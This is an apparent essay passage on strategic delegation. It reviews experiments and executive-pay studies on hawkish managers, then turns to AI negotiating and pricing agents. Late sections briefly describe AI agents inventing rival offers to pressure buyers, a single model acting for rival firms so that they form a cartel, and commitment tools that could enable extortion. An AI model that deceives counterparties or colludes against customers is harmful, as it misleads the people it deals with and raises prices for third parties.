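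Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) ran the best-known laboratory test of delegated bargaining, reported in *Bargaining through agents*. They wanted to explain why people who bargain face to face in the laboratory almost always find the available gains, while bargaining outside it often breaks down. They suspected that the difference was due to agents, who do much of the bargaining in real life. When they compared bargaining between principals with bargaining between principals' agents, they found that agents substantially increased inefficiency. The theory of rival commitments would predict this result, but it doesn't prove that the agents were strategically tough, because an intermediary can also lose a deal through misunderstanding or lack of interest.

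Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment shows that rival commitments needn't prevent a deal. Pairs divided €12. One person proposed a split, and the other set the lowest offer they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some sessions the responder could announce a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. In others both could announce minimums at the same time, which is close to the game with $100.

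A selfish responder who can commit alone should demand €10 of the €12, because the proposer would get only €2 without a deal. But responders demanded only about half. When both sides could commit, both tended to ask for half. By the late rounds, pairs were collecting almost all the available money whether one or both sides could commit, while pairs who couldn't commit still failed to reach some deals.

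The equal split probably helped each side tell which of the many equilibria the other had in mind. Commitments in the experiment were also certain to hold, unlike those in Crawford's model. The participants set their own minimums, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about agents. It suggests that binding minimums do little harm when everyone knows they are binding and can see an obvious fair division.

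In another experiment, proposers hired agents from a competitive market to make their offers for them (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015, *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*). Offers were significantly higher when proposers had to use agents than when they made the offers themselves, contrary to several earlier studies. Choy and colleagues conclude that the other side's power to reject an offer and the structure of the agent's contract can both matter a great deal. For instance, an agent who earns nothing from a rejected offer has a good reason not to make a very low one.

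## What experiments and pay data show about human managers

An owner gains from a hawkish manager only if the rival's manager sees the contract and gives way. In theory the rival's manager does give way, because that is the best reply. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested this on 72 students in Berlin. The students playing managers didn't give way, and most of those playing owners kept to loyal contracts.

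### Two contracts in Berlin

The market in the experiment has the same arithmetic as the running quantity example, because the gap between the highest price and the unit cost is again 60. The price is 60 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Each of the two firms had one student as owner and another as manager. At the start of each of 15 "years", each owner chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus of 12 per unit, the equilibrium distortion. All four students saw both contracts, and then each manager chose to make 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

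In theory, both owners choose the bonus, both managers make 24 units, and each owner earns about 288 points instead of 400. But the owners in the experiment chose the bonus only 16 to 27 per cent of the time, depending on the version. In one version, where firms met a new rival each year and managers set output four times a year, no owner chose the bonus in the last five years.

The reason lies in what managers did when only one of the two had a bonus (average units made):

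| | Manager without a bonus | Manager with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 16 | 28 |
| Same rival throughout | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| New rival each year, four decisions a year | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| New rival each year, one decision a year | 20.6 | 26.3 |

The manager without a bonus should have cut output from 20 units to 16, but made more than 20 on average in every version. When the same two firms met throughout, an owner who offered a bonus when the rival did not earned about 293 points, while two owners who both paid on profit earned roughly 420 each. Given how the managers behaved, paying on profit was the better choice whatever the rival owner did, so the owners no longer faced a dilemma.

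Huck and colleagues think the managers disliked earning less than someone in the same position. The pay formulas imply that managers could narrow the gap while giving up little of their own pay. A manager without a bonus who made the predicted 16 units would earn about 33 points, while the rival would earn about 68. Making 20 units instead would reduce that manager's pay by about 2 points and the rival's by about 15.

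Some of the owners' early choices may simply have been cooperation, which is common in prisoner's dilemmas. But cooperation in such experiments usually declines with experience, whereas the share of loyal contracts rose in two of the three versions and didn't change significantly in the third.

The theory can therefore fail even when contracts are public, binding and cost the owner nothing. It is less clear how far this applies to companies. In the versions with four decisions a year, the only owner to distort its manager's incentives should have gained about 50 points, worth about 8 pfennigs (4 euro cents) per decision. Owners could not fire a manager who overproduced out of spite. The bonus came in only one size, so nobody could test whether a smaller one would have caused less resentment.

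### Giving owners more choice

*Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues, 2016) reports a later, larger experiment with 144 students in Spain. Each owner chose between a profit-and-sales contract and a relative-performance contract, then set the weight on the firm's own profit anywhere from 0 to 1. Owners and managers stayed together for 50 rounds, and their firm faced a randomly chosen rival in each round.

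Owners chose relative-performance pay 72 per cent of the time. Its share rose from below 40 per cent in the first round to nearly 90 per cent in the last. This fits the theory, because owners lose less when both use it. Only 4 to 6 per cent of contracts had a weight of 1, which makes the manager fully loyal.

The design made loyalty unlikely to show up, so this result may conflict less with the Berlin result than it appears to. The loyal contract was at the end of the scale, so an owner who picked a weight at random or chose one near the middle counted as distorting. The average weights were near the middle, ranging from 0.47 to 0.62 across all combinations of contracts, while the theoretical predictions ranged from 0 to 1.

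Managers responded to their own contracts. When both firms used relative-performance pay, moving a manager's weight from 0 to 1 lowered output by about 28 units, from a typical level of about 359. But the rival's weight had no statistically significant effect on a manager's output. So owners could make their own managers somewhat more aggressive, without any clear sign that this made the other manager produce less. An early version of the study, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), reported that output didn't respond to the contracts at all, and suggested that the theory left out people's concern for fairness.

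If both firms had used loyal managers who calculated correctly, each would have made 267 units and earned about 71,000 points a round. With relative-performance pay on both sides, they earned about 20,000. More than half of that shortfall came from managers who overproduced or chose erratically even given the incentives in their contracts, so the delegation race explains only part of it.

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, avoided the problem with the scale. Their 180 participants in the Netherlands played an abstract game with no mention of firms. Each principal chose a weight between 0 and 2 for its own payoff, and the rest of the agent's objective (1 minus that weight) went on the rival's payoff. A loyal agent had a weight of 1, in the middle. Above 1, the agent lost when the rival gained. Half the sessions used strategic substitutes and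 half used complements, with reaction functions equally steep in both:

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Weight predicted by theory | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Principal's payoff with loyal agents, in theory | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Principal's payoff with distorted agents, in theory | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Principal's actual payoff | 64.5 | 44.6 |

This experiment's results with substitutes are the clearest laboratory example of the trap. Principals chose hawkish agents 74 per cent of the time and earned less than they would, in theory, have earned with loyal agents. With complements, they should have chosen dovish agents and gained, but about 60 per cent of their choices were hawkish and they gained almost nothing.

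Potters and Yang attribute the second result to the agents, who behaved more cooperatively than their contracts gave them reason to. A principal whose agent is already soft doesn't need to soften it further. Given the agents' actual behavior, Potters and Yang calculate that the best weight was about 1.10 with complements and 1.16 with substitutes.

The substitutes group therefore went well past the point where distortion was profitable. Their most common choice was 2, the highest weight available. Some of them may have wanted to beat the other side. The average was above 1 in both groups, so the gap between the groups is better evidence of strategic thinking. The gap is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but it is 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.8.

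Agents also responded weakly to the rival's contract. With substitutes, an agent made about 0.11 fewer units for each one-point rise in the rival's weight, while the theory implies a cut of about 0.36 around the contracts that principals typically chose. Agents in the weaker position punished hawkish rivals here too, but not enough to make hawkish contracts clearly unprofitable.

Neither of these experiments repeats the Berlin design, so all three results can be right. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Du, Heywood and Ye, in which one owner sought profit and the other sought to maximise social welfare. The results partly confirmed the theory, but only after owners had practised with robot managers. We would expect this if the theory is wrong more about how managers behave than about how owners reason.

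### Executives' pay and their rivals' results

Companies make decisions with real money at stake, but researchers can't assign them a type of competition or a contract. Instead, they usually test whether pay varies across industries as the theory predicts.

Paying executives less when their industry does well filters out luck, yet American companies seldom seemed to do this. In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) argued that such pay would make executives compete too fiercely, so owners who want softer competition should instead reward executives for their rivals' success, especially in competitive industries. In data on American executives, pay rose with rivals' performance, and more so in more competitive industries. A 1996 version of the paper had also found a weaker link between pay and performance in those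 industries.

These results fit price competition, where the theory recommends a positive weight on the rival's profit. They could also arise if companies raise pay during an industry boom to keep executives who are getting better offers elsewhere, without considering how rivals will set their prices.

Studies disagree on whether managers' pay rises or falls with their industry's performance. Aggarwal and Samwick list earlier studies in which pay rose with industry performance among banks and Japanese firms, and one in which it rose with the industry's accounting results but fell with its stock returns. They had also found signs that short-term pay filters out industry luck while long-term pay rises with it. Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues (2021), in *Product market peers and relative performance evaluation*, argue that earlier tests of filtering gave weak and inconsistent results because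 they identified companies' competitors imprecisely. They instead choose competitors by how similar their products are. If their criticism is right, it also weakens the case for strategic pay, which relies on knowing who the rivals are.

Kedia (2006) ran a sharper test by separating industries in which actions are substitutes from those in which they are complements, based on estimates of whether a firm's marginal profit falls or rises when its rivals sell more. According to Potters and Yang's summary, executives' pay followed profit less closely and sales more closely in the substitutes industries. Fershtman and Judd predicted this pattern, but industries differ in many other ways. For instance, if the substitutes group contains more heavy industry, profits there may swing with commodity prices, and sales may simply be a fairer measure of a manager's performance.

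Bloomfield's University of Chicago dissertation found that revenue-based pay for chief executives was more common where a commitment to aggressive competition would bring a larger benefit. Potters and Yang describe a 2018 version, which found that among industries that compete on quantity, revenue-based pay was more common in the more concentrated ones, but only after a new rule made companies disclose how they paid their executives. It found no such pattern in price-setting industries.

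A contract works as a commitment only if rivals can see it, so the theory predicts this timing. If companies were using revenue targets only to motivate executives or to spare them risk, disclosure shouldn't have mattered. Some doubt remains because a disclosure rule also changes how much researchers can see. Bloomfield had no reliable data to test whether owners in price-setting industries choose dovish pay.

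### When the owner also owns the rival

Large investment funds often hold shares in several competing companies, which economists call common ownership. When one of these companies takes customers from another, the fund loses on the second holding. Antón, Ederer and colleagues argue in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2022, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023) that common ownership affects how companies pay their chief executives.

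In their model, a well-motivated chief executive cuts costs, which leads to lower prices that hurt the rival. An investor who owns both firms therefore cares less about motivating either executive and accepts executive pay that depends less on performance. The executives don't need to know who owns the rival or be told to compete less aggressively. Robert Jackson, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, objected in 2018 that it was unclear how top executives' pay could influence the people who set prices. In this model, those people simply maximise profit given their firm's costs, which are higher because the executive made less effort.

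To measure common ownership, Antón and colleagues estimate the weight that a firm's shareholders would want it to put on a rival's profit:

w = Σxy / Σx²,

where x is an investor's share of the firm, y is the same investor's share of the rival, and the sums cover all investors. Suppose a firm has two large investors with 10 per cent each, and one of them also owns 10 per cent of the rival. Ignoring small shareholders, w is then 0.5, so a dollar of the rival's profit counts for 50 cents.

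The sample covers listed American companies from 1992 to 2019. The main measure of incentives is how much a chief executive's wealth changes with the company's value, relative to annual pay. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership is associated with a 10.5 per cent fall in this sensitivity, after allowing for fixed differences between companies and for trends in each industry. With other measures of ownership or incentives, the fall is between about 5 and 11 per cent. For a typical chief executive of a very large company, a 50 per cent rise in the company's value would add about $148 million to their wealth, and this gain would be roughly $15 million smaller at the higher level of common ownership.

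Investors may choose companies for reasons that also affect pay, so Antón and colleagues looked for changes in ownership that the companies hadn't caused. When a company joins the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, funds that track the index have to buy its shares. These funds already own shares in its rivals in the index, so the rivals' shareholders stay the same but now also have a stake in the newcomer.

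In the years after such an addition, the sensitivity of the rivals' chief executives' pay fell by 16.4 per cent relative to companies in other industries (10.1 per cent under a different definition of industries). There was no difference beforehand, and the effect grew over time. When the newcomer moved up from one of S&P's indexes of smaller companies, common ownership barely changed and neither did pay. This makes it fairly convincing that the change in ownership affected pay, rather than any disruption to the industry from a newcomer big enough to join the index.

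The paper doesn't show that competition became softer, because its empirical part doesn't measure executives' effort, costs or prices. A common owner benefits from the rival's profit, so an executive who goes easy on the rival is doing what the owner wants, and this isn't a delegation race. The study is evidence that shareholders' interests in a rival are reflected in executives' pay, but it doesn't establish whether an owner with no such interest would distort the manager's objective to gain an advantage.

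Liang reports a more direct effect, from the merger of the fund managers BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors. Companies began to reward executives for the stock returns of rivals that the merged fund manager also owned. The increase was between 48 and 172 per cent of the reward for the company's own return. The top of that range is hard to believe of an ordinary pay plan, because the increase alone would exceed the reward for the company's own return. Antón and colleagues avoided this merger, which other researchers have criticised as a way of identifying the effects of common ownership on individual firms.

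### Market-share bonuses and company structure

Ritz found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all told shareholders in their 2004 statements that market share was among the things executive pay rewarded. General Motors described its targets as "very aggressive". It also published monthly production figures and schedules, so rivals could see much of what it was doing. In June 2005 its discounts averaged $7,032 a vehicle, compared with Toyota's $4,022. Ritz attributes the squeeze on American carmakers' profits to their incentives.

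The statements show that owners who say they want to maximise shareholder value sometimes pay for something else, but not how much weight market share had next to profit. The executives also received pay linked to the share price. Market share is a useful measure of performance because it doesn't fall when a recession hits every carmaker at once. At General Motors, management recommended the aggressive targets, as Baumol's size-loving managers would also have done. Ritz calls the evidence suggestive but selective, which seems about right.

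Even a full copy of a bonus plan can mislead, because a company's structure also affects how its managers compete. In the running quantity example, a marketing manager might get a bonus of $12 a unit while a separate production department charges marketing $52 for a unit that costs $40 to make. The $12 markup cancels the bonus, so the manager behaves like a loyal one, but an outsider who saw only the bonus would call the contract hawkish.

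Vroom (2006) models this kind of markup in *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*. Two quantity-setting firms first choose whether to separate production from marketing, then how much the marketing manager's pay depends on the rival's profit. If the production departments have enough bargaining power, the firms earn more than under direct play. Identical firms may choose opposite designs, where one separates its departments and penalises its manager for the rival's profit, while the other keeps central control and rewards its manager for the rival's profit.

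Vroom illustrates the model with the market for turbine generators, where General Electric and Westinghouse were longtime rivals. General Electric was decentralised and focused on its competitors, while Westinghouse kept tight central control. The example doesn't test the model, and it would match fully only if Westinghouse had also paid its managers more when General Electric did well. For researchers who use pay data, the practical lesson is that the effect of a bonus depends on the costs the manager faces inside the company.

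### Do owners really hire hawks to move their rivals?

Even if all these findings are correct, any of three ordinary reasons for rewarding sales could produce the same contracts in an industry where firms ignored their rivals. Sales may be easier to attribute to a manager's effort than profit is, and rewarding market share protects managers from slumps they didn't cause. Managers with influence over their own pay will also prefer targets that reward size.

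Those reasons are absent from the laboratory, but the experiments give the weakest support to the theory's crucial step, that a manager cuts output after seeing a rival's bonus plan. The Berlin managers raised output when the theory implies they should have cut it. The Spanish managers showed no significant response to the rival's contract, and the Dutch agents' response was less than a third of the predicted size. The company studies measure pay and don't test this step.

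The ordinary reasons for paying managers on revenue don't explain the pattern Bloomfield found. Revenue targets became more common in concentrated industries only where firms compete on quantity, and only once rivals could read about the targets. If the targets were just a handy way to measure effort, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern. A taste for winning doesn't explain the Dutch result either, because principals chose more hawkish agents with substitutes than with complements. The strategic motive seems real, but it probably accounts for only a small part of why companies pay for sales.

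In a quantity-setting industry, sales bonuses lead to overproduction and hurt owners whatever the motive for paying them. But the motive affects which remedies would work. If rivals could no longer see the contracts, owners who reward sales only to make rivals cut output would stop, while those who have nothing better to measure would continue.

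## How setting an AI agent's objective differs from hiring a manager

Someone selling a used car can tell an AI agent to get at least $9,000 and let it negotiate with the buyer's agent, which has its own instructions. Both the seller and the buyer may want an agent that bargains harder than they would themselves, for the same reason that an owner might want a manager who ignores costs. Firms face a similar choice when they let software set their prices or negotiate with suppliers.

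Businesses are preparing to deal with personal agents. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, the chief executive of a company that uses AI tools to help people buy cars told Kern (2026) that Walmart was developing systems to let approved shopping agents see its stock and make purchases.

### Misleading your own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) is the closest match to the theory of managers. Each user enters information about themselves into a learning agent, as an advertiser might before leaving the bidding to software. The agents then play each other many times. Each learns to minimise regret, so that in the long run no single fixed action would have done noticeably better against what the others did. The agent calculates regret from the information its user entered, and the user can choose to enter false information.

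In one of their examples, two firms that compete by choosing quantities each report a unit cost to an agent. Multiplying the profits by 14,400 gives exactly the profits in the running quantity example. A firm gains if it is the only one to understate its cost, but both lose if both do. The users end up in the same position as Fershtman and Judd's owners, even though there are no managers to pay.

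When both firms misreport, the more efficient one can gain. In the earlier example with unit costs of $40 and $55, its profit rises from $625 to $648. Kolumbus and Nisan state that neither firm gains as long as both stay in the market, which is true of equal firms but not in this example.

Their agents also don't accept costs below zero, so two firms that produce for free can't understate their costs, and both report them truthfully. The designer of the form that users fill in therefore limits how far users can distort what they enter.

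Misreporting does no harm in some other games. In variants of matching pennies, each user gains by being the only one to misreport, but when both misreport in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been truthful. In another example, misreporting leaves both users better off. Kolumbus and Nisan also found that bidding agents reverse the usual advice about auctions. Users should tell their agents the truth when the winner pays their own bid, but not when the winner pays the second-highest bid.

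### Private instructions that can change in seconds

Fershtman and Judd assume that rivals see a manager's contract and that it stays in force. A user's instructions to an AI agent are normally private, and the user can rewrite them during a negotiation. A rival won't give way to an objective it can't see or doesn't expect to last, so these differences make a race less likely.

Learning agents partly avoid the problem. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents see only each other's actions, not each other's instructions. If one firm's agent in the running example keeps making 30 units, the rival's agent learns that its best reply is 15, whatever the reason for the 30. A secret distortion therefore lowers the owner's profit at first but raises it once the rival's agent has adjusted.

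An owner also gains less by rewriting the instructions when the rival's agent keeps learning. The owner could wait until the rival had cut back and then switch to a loyal agent, but the rival's agent would soon learn to expand again. A hidden race is therefore most plausible where the same agents meet thousands of times, as in online advertising, and least plausible in the one-off sale of a car.

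### Pricing software as a commitment

Some software does stay in force for a long time. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed its prices daily, and two changed theirs early every Sunday morning. The two fastest responded to price changes by the slower ones. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

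Brown and MacKay explain the gap with a model in which a slow retailer knows that its fast rival will respond to any price it sets. In the earlier example of two brands that compete on price, suppose one firm's software instantly sets the most profitable price in response to the other firm's. The slower firm then raises its price from $80 to $82.86, because it knows the software will follow, and earns $1,607. The faster firm charges $80.71 and earns $1,658. These are the same profits as when one owner hires a dovish manager and the other a loyal one.

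Both firms gain and their customers pay higher prices, as the theory predicts for strategic complements. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the retailers' data and estimated that the algorithms raised prices by 5 per cent on average and profits by 10 per cent, compared with a market where all the retailers set prices at the same moment. That comparison depends on the model, since nobody observed the same market without the software. Shipping costs don't seem to explain the price gaps, but differences between the retailers' customers might.

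A firm can also program a rule that it wouldn't follow if it decided afresh each time. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival can't win customers from the retailer by cutting its price, because the gap will still be $3, so the rule weakens competition even though it sounds aggressive. In the two-brand example, the rival would charge $98.50 and the retailer $95.50, close to the $100 a cartel would charge.

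The retailer would earn $1,873, more than the $1,800 it would get in a cartel, and the rival would earn $1,711. At that point the retailer could gain another $118 by dropping the rule and charging about $84.63. If the rival expected that, it wouldn't raise its price so far.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyse this combination of speed and commitment in general. One firm can push prices far above the competitive level even if its rival considers only current profit, and customers can end up worse off than under collusion. Brown and MacKay write that firms rarely change their pricing rules, even when the software changes prices all day. Part of their evidence is advertising, such as one vendor's promise that firms can "set it and forget it".

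Owners of pricing software have more control than owners who hire managers, because they can write the reaction function themselves instead of influencing a manager through pay. Suppose each firm's software raises its price by 25 cents for every dollar the rival raises its own, and the owners choose the rest of the rule to maximise profit. The price settles at $83.64, as it does with dovish managers. If the response is 50 cents, the price is $88, and it approaches the cartel's $100 as the response approaches a dollar.

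Firms can also choose how fast their software learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose algorithms are likely to charge a high price at first and gradually learn to charge a low one, which is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. If undercutting is more profitable against a high-priced rival, prices are strategic substitutes in this model, and each firm always wants to learn faster. If undercutting is more profitable against a low-priced rival, prices are strategic complements. A fast learner then also speeds up its rival's move to the low price, so both firms may choose slow algorithms and keep prices high for longer.

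The race for speed when products are substitutes shows that firms can distort something other than the agent's objective. It isn't a trap by the strict definition, because owners who set prices themselves would have charged the low price from the start.

### An agent without a salary or a career

When an owner gains little from distorting a manager's objective, as in the price example, a small rise in the manager's pay can cancel the gain. An owner can give an AI agent almost any commercial objective for the same fee, so even small gains from distortion become worth having, and a race becomes more likely.

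Concern for their careers also restrains human agents, but not AI agents. A lawyer who stonewalls for every client may find that other lawyers stop returning their calls, and a manager who loses money for years on the owner's orders may struggle to find another job.

An unpaid agent also lacks one reason to spend less than its owner would. In the earlier lobbying example, lobbyists spent less than the owners would have because they paid the costs themselves but received only a share of the prize. An AI agent has no stake of its own, so if it simply maximises the owner's expected gain, it will spend as much as the owner would have.

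### Agents that miss the target

An owner may also get an agent that is tougher or milder than they asked for. In experiments described in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), language models were given cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish roles, and their willingness to cooperate changed accordingly. But in an online shopping task, a model's earlier training could override what the user wanted. A user who asks for a tough agent may therefore get a fairly mild one, which makes a race less likely.

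Agents also make plain mistakes. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that language models bargaining over consumer goods sometimes overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents in supply-chain bargaining against the theoretical equilibrium, partly to catch agents that delay too long or accept deals worse than no deal. A firm can use the same agent to bargain with thousands of suppliers it could not otherwise afford to bargain with individually, so a systematic error would affect every contract.

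An agent that overshoots its instructions makes the trap worse. Suppose that in the running quantity example an agent doubles the distortion it is given. If only one owner distorts and asks for the ideal $15, the agent applies $30 and makes 40 units, and the owner earns $400, no more than with a loyal agent. If both owners ask for $12 and get $24, each earns $112 instead of $288. Owners who knew about the doubling would ask for half as much. When they can't predict the agent's behavior, a hawkish instruction is risky, especially in bargaining, where a little too much toughness can lose the whole deal.

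### The developer's rules

A manager's objective depends on the owner and the manager. An AI agent also has a developer, whose training limits the objectives a user can give it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to help the people it works for while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that a few "hard constraints" cover things Claude should never do. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Claude's Constitution Is an Excellent Guide for Humans Too*, Claude should be courteous to other people's agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions.

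If Claude follows these rules, it shouldn't use certain hawkish tactics, such as inventing a rival offer to frighten a buyer. But a seller could still make it a hawkish agent by telling it to ask for a high price and refuse to lower it.

The rules also work a little like the owners' pact to keep loyal managers. Everyone who uses Claude gives up the option of a deceptive agent. Users can't easily undo this, because rewriting a prompt doesn't retrain the model. But the rules don't apply to people on the other side who use a different developer's model.

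Anthropic seems to be considering how far such rules should go. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) says Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Possible uses range from haggling over goods to negotiating a salary. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026) says the company was working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment, and the story relies on unnamed people close to the company.

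The company was also weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", and how often it should check with its user during a negotiation. The frequency of checking affects commitment, because an agent that has to ask before every concession can receive new orders at any time, so the other side has less reason to believe that its limit is final.

According to Colliander, Anthropic had explored having the user sign a document, like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the other side could read the document and the user couldn't replace it until the talks ended, an order to pay no more than $16,000 would work as well as the board of directors in Schelling's house sale. So a document that safeguards users could also make hawkish instructions more effective.

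### When one model acts for both sides

Rival firms have different managers, but two people negotiating with each other may well use the same AI model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experimental marketplace, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies AI providers that each advise many people and try to maximise their own clients' total payoff. If each provider advises only one side, such as only buyers or only sellers, the outcomes of a single round are the same as if people had decided for themselves. The outcomes can differ when a provider has clients on both sides, because its advice to one client then affects another of its clients.

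The main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate lose 2 each, and two who defect lose 4 each. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. One provider advises 90 per cent of the players on each side, and another advises the rest. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and they lose 2.3 on average. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they lose 0.4 on average. Both groups do better than they would have without advice, when every player would have lost 4.

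In practice, clients who noticed the small provider's advantage could switch to it. Under the same payoffs, the pattern can last until the small provider has 40 per cent of the market, after which it no longer benefits from always defecting. Being small also isn't an advantage in every game. In a game where players win by choosing what the majority chooses, the larger provider's clients do better.

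Shaki and colleagues show that if the same players meet repeatedly, providers can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. They present this as a possible future, not a description of today's models, which developers mostly train to answer one user at a time.

Their result also assumes that clients do as they are told. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) considers players who hand their decisions to a single intermediary but can opt out. In the prisoner's dilemma, the intermediary can sustain cooperation only if it can punish those who leave, for instance by making everyone else defect against them. Otherwise each player would leave and defect.

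A shared model could therefore weaken the race, but this may harm people other than the principals. If one provider acted for both firms in the running quantity example and maximised their total profit, it would have each firm make 15 units. The owners would avoid the losses from the race by forming a cartel, possibly without ever speaking to each other.

### Inspecting and certifying software

A firm can't observe the motives of a rival's manager, but it may be able to read a rival's program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models that write programs to play for them, and argues that regulators or security teams can audit such programs more easily. A rival that can confirm an agent is hawkish has a reason to give way, which makes a race more likely.

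But a program can also respond to the rival's program, which can let both owners avoid ending up worse off. Suppose both owners in the running example submit a program that makes 20 units if the rival's program is an exact copy and 24 units otherwise. An owner who submitted anything else would earn at most $324 instead of $400, so neither has a reason to change.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) credits this idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who published it in 2004, but warns that the other side may not be able to inspect all the code and that the code's owner may change it afterwards. A large language model is also much harder to read than a short program that sets a quantity.

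The systems in development would verify less than this. The car-buying executive whom Kern interviewed also described the Personal Agent Protocol, a plan by Meta and the software company Sierra to let businesses recognise authorised agents. This would confirm that an agent represents a customer, but it wouldn't reveal the customer's limit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and proposes tools that would enforce an agent's commitments, perhaps by connecting it to escrow payments or legal contracts. Such tools could help people trust each other, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to commit could also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

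As Colliander describes their proposal, Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price. They suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The effect on a race depends on what the certificate covers. It would let an agent commit if it proved that the agent will never accept less than $70 out of $100, but not if it proved only that the agent is competent and loyal.

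### Would developers gain by selling hawks?

Competition may push developers towards hawkish agents because users want an agent that gets them a good deal. Kolumbus and Nisan expect that if a platform's own agent serves advertisers badly, another company will offer them a better one. Researchers are already training more partisan agents. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents that resist manipulation and keep the other side from working out their user's private information.

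An agent that perfectly pursues its user's goals, however, isn't distorted, no matter how hard it bargains. Using it is equivalent to direct play. To start a delegation race, a developer would have to sell agents that reject deals their users would have accepted. Developers are better placed to do this than users because they can make an agent's toughness public and lasting. If car dealers learned that one brand of agent always rejected discounts below 10 per cent, they might start offering its users 10 per cent.

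On the other hand, skill may sell better than toughness. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that AI agents differ enormously in how well they negotiate. In an Anthropic experiment that Colliander describes, a more capable model improved a user's results about six times as much as an instruction to be ruthless. A developer with customers on both sides of a negotiation also gets complaints from both when it collapses. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* reports that the law hasn't settled whether the AI provider, the organisation using the agent or the person who wrote its instructions is responsible for its deals. A developer that might be liable for an agent's conduct has a reason to keep it mild.

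The case against selling aggressive agents seems stronger for the largest developers, whose agents will often meet copies of themselves. Much like the small provider in the prisoner's dilemma, a small newcomer has the most to gain from selling them, because its agents would mostly face other companies' mild ones.

Both cases assume that users can tell how well their agents did. According to Colliander, stronger models got better deals in Project Deal, but the participants didn't notice the difference. If users can't tell, a developer might attract more customers with an agent that sounds tough than with one that gets good terms.

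## What happens when AI agents are told to be tough

Researchers can test for the trap directly with AI agents, because they can run the same negotiation hundreds of times and change one line of the instructions. They couldn't run General Motors twice, once with market-share bonuses and once without.

Suppose each principal can send either a loyal agent or a hawkish one, which most of these studies call tough or aggressive. The test needs four averages, because a principal's own agent can be loyal or hawkish and so can the other side's. Let d₁ be 1 if the principal's own agent is hawkish and 0 if it is loyal, and let d₂ be the same for the other side. The principal's average result is then

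V = a + b·d₁ + c·d₂ + e·d₁d₂.

Here a is the result with two loyal agents, b is the gain from being the only one to send a hawk, c is the effect of sending a loyal agent against a hawk, and e is any additional effect when two hawks meet. In the running quantity example, a is $400, b is $50, c is −$175 and e is $13.

The race is a trap if b + e is positive, so that a principal gains by using a hawk even against another hawk, and b + c + e is negative, so that both principals lose when both use hawks. In the quantity example, b + e is $63 and b + c + e is −$112.

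Most experiments estimate something close to b. Such an estimate can show that people are tempted to send hawks, but not that they all end up worse off. Comparing the hawks in a market with the loyal agents they beat overestimates b, because it gives b − c. In the quantity example, b − c is $225, although the lone hawk's owner gained only $50.

When two agents bargain over a price, whatever one side gains the other loses. Tough agents can therefore leave both principals worse off only if some deals fail or if reaching them uses up time or money. A study that measures only prices can't detect these losses.

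A good test would also show whether the other agent gives way. The students in Berlin did not, and produced more when they should have produced less.

### Aggressive instructions in Project Deal

For a week in December 2025, Claude agents in Project Deal traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions, and after that nobody could intervene. In the one market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

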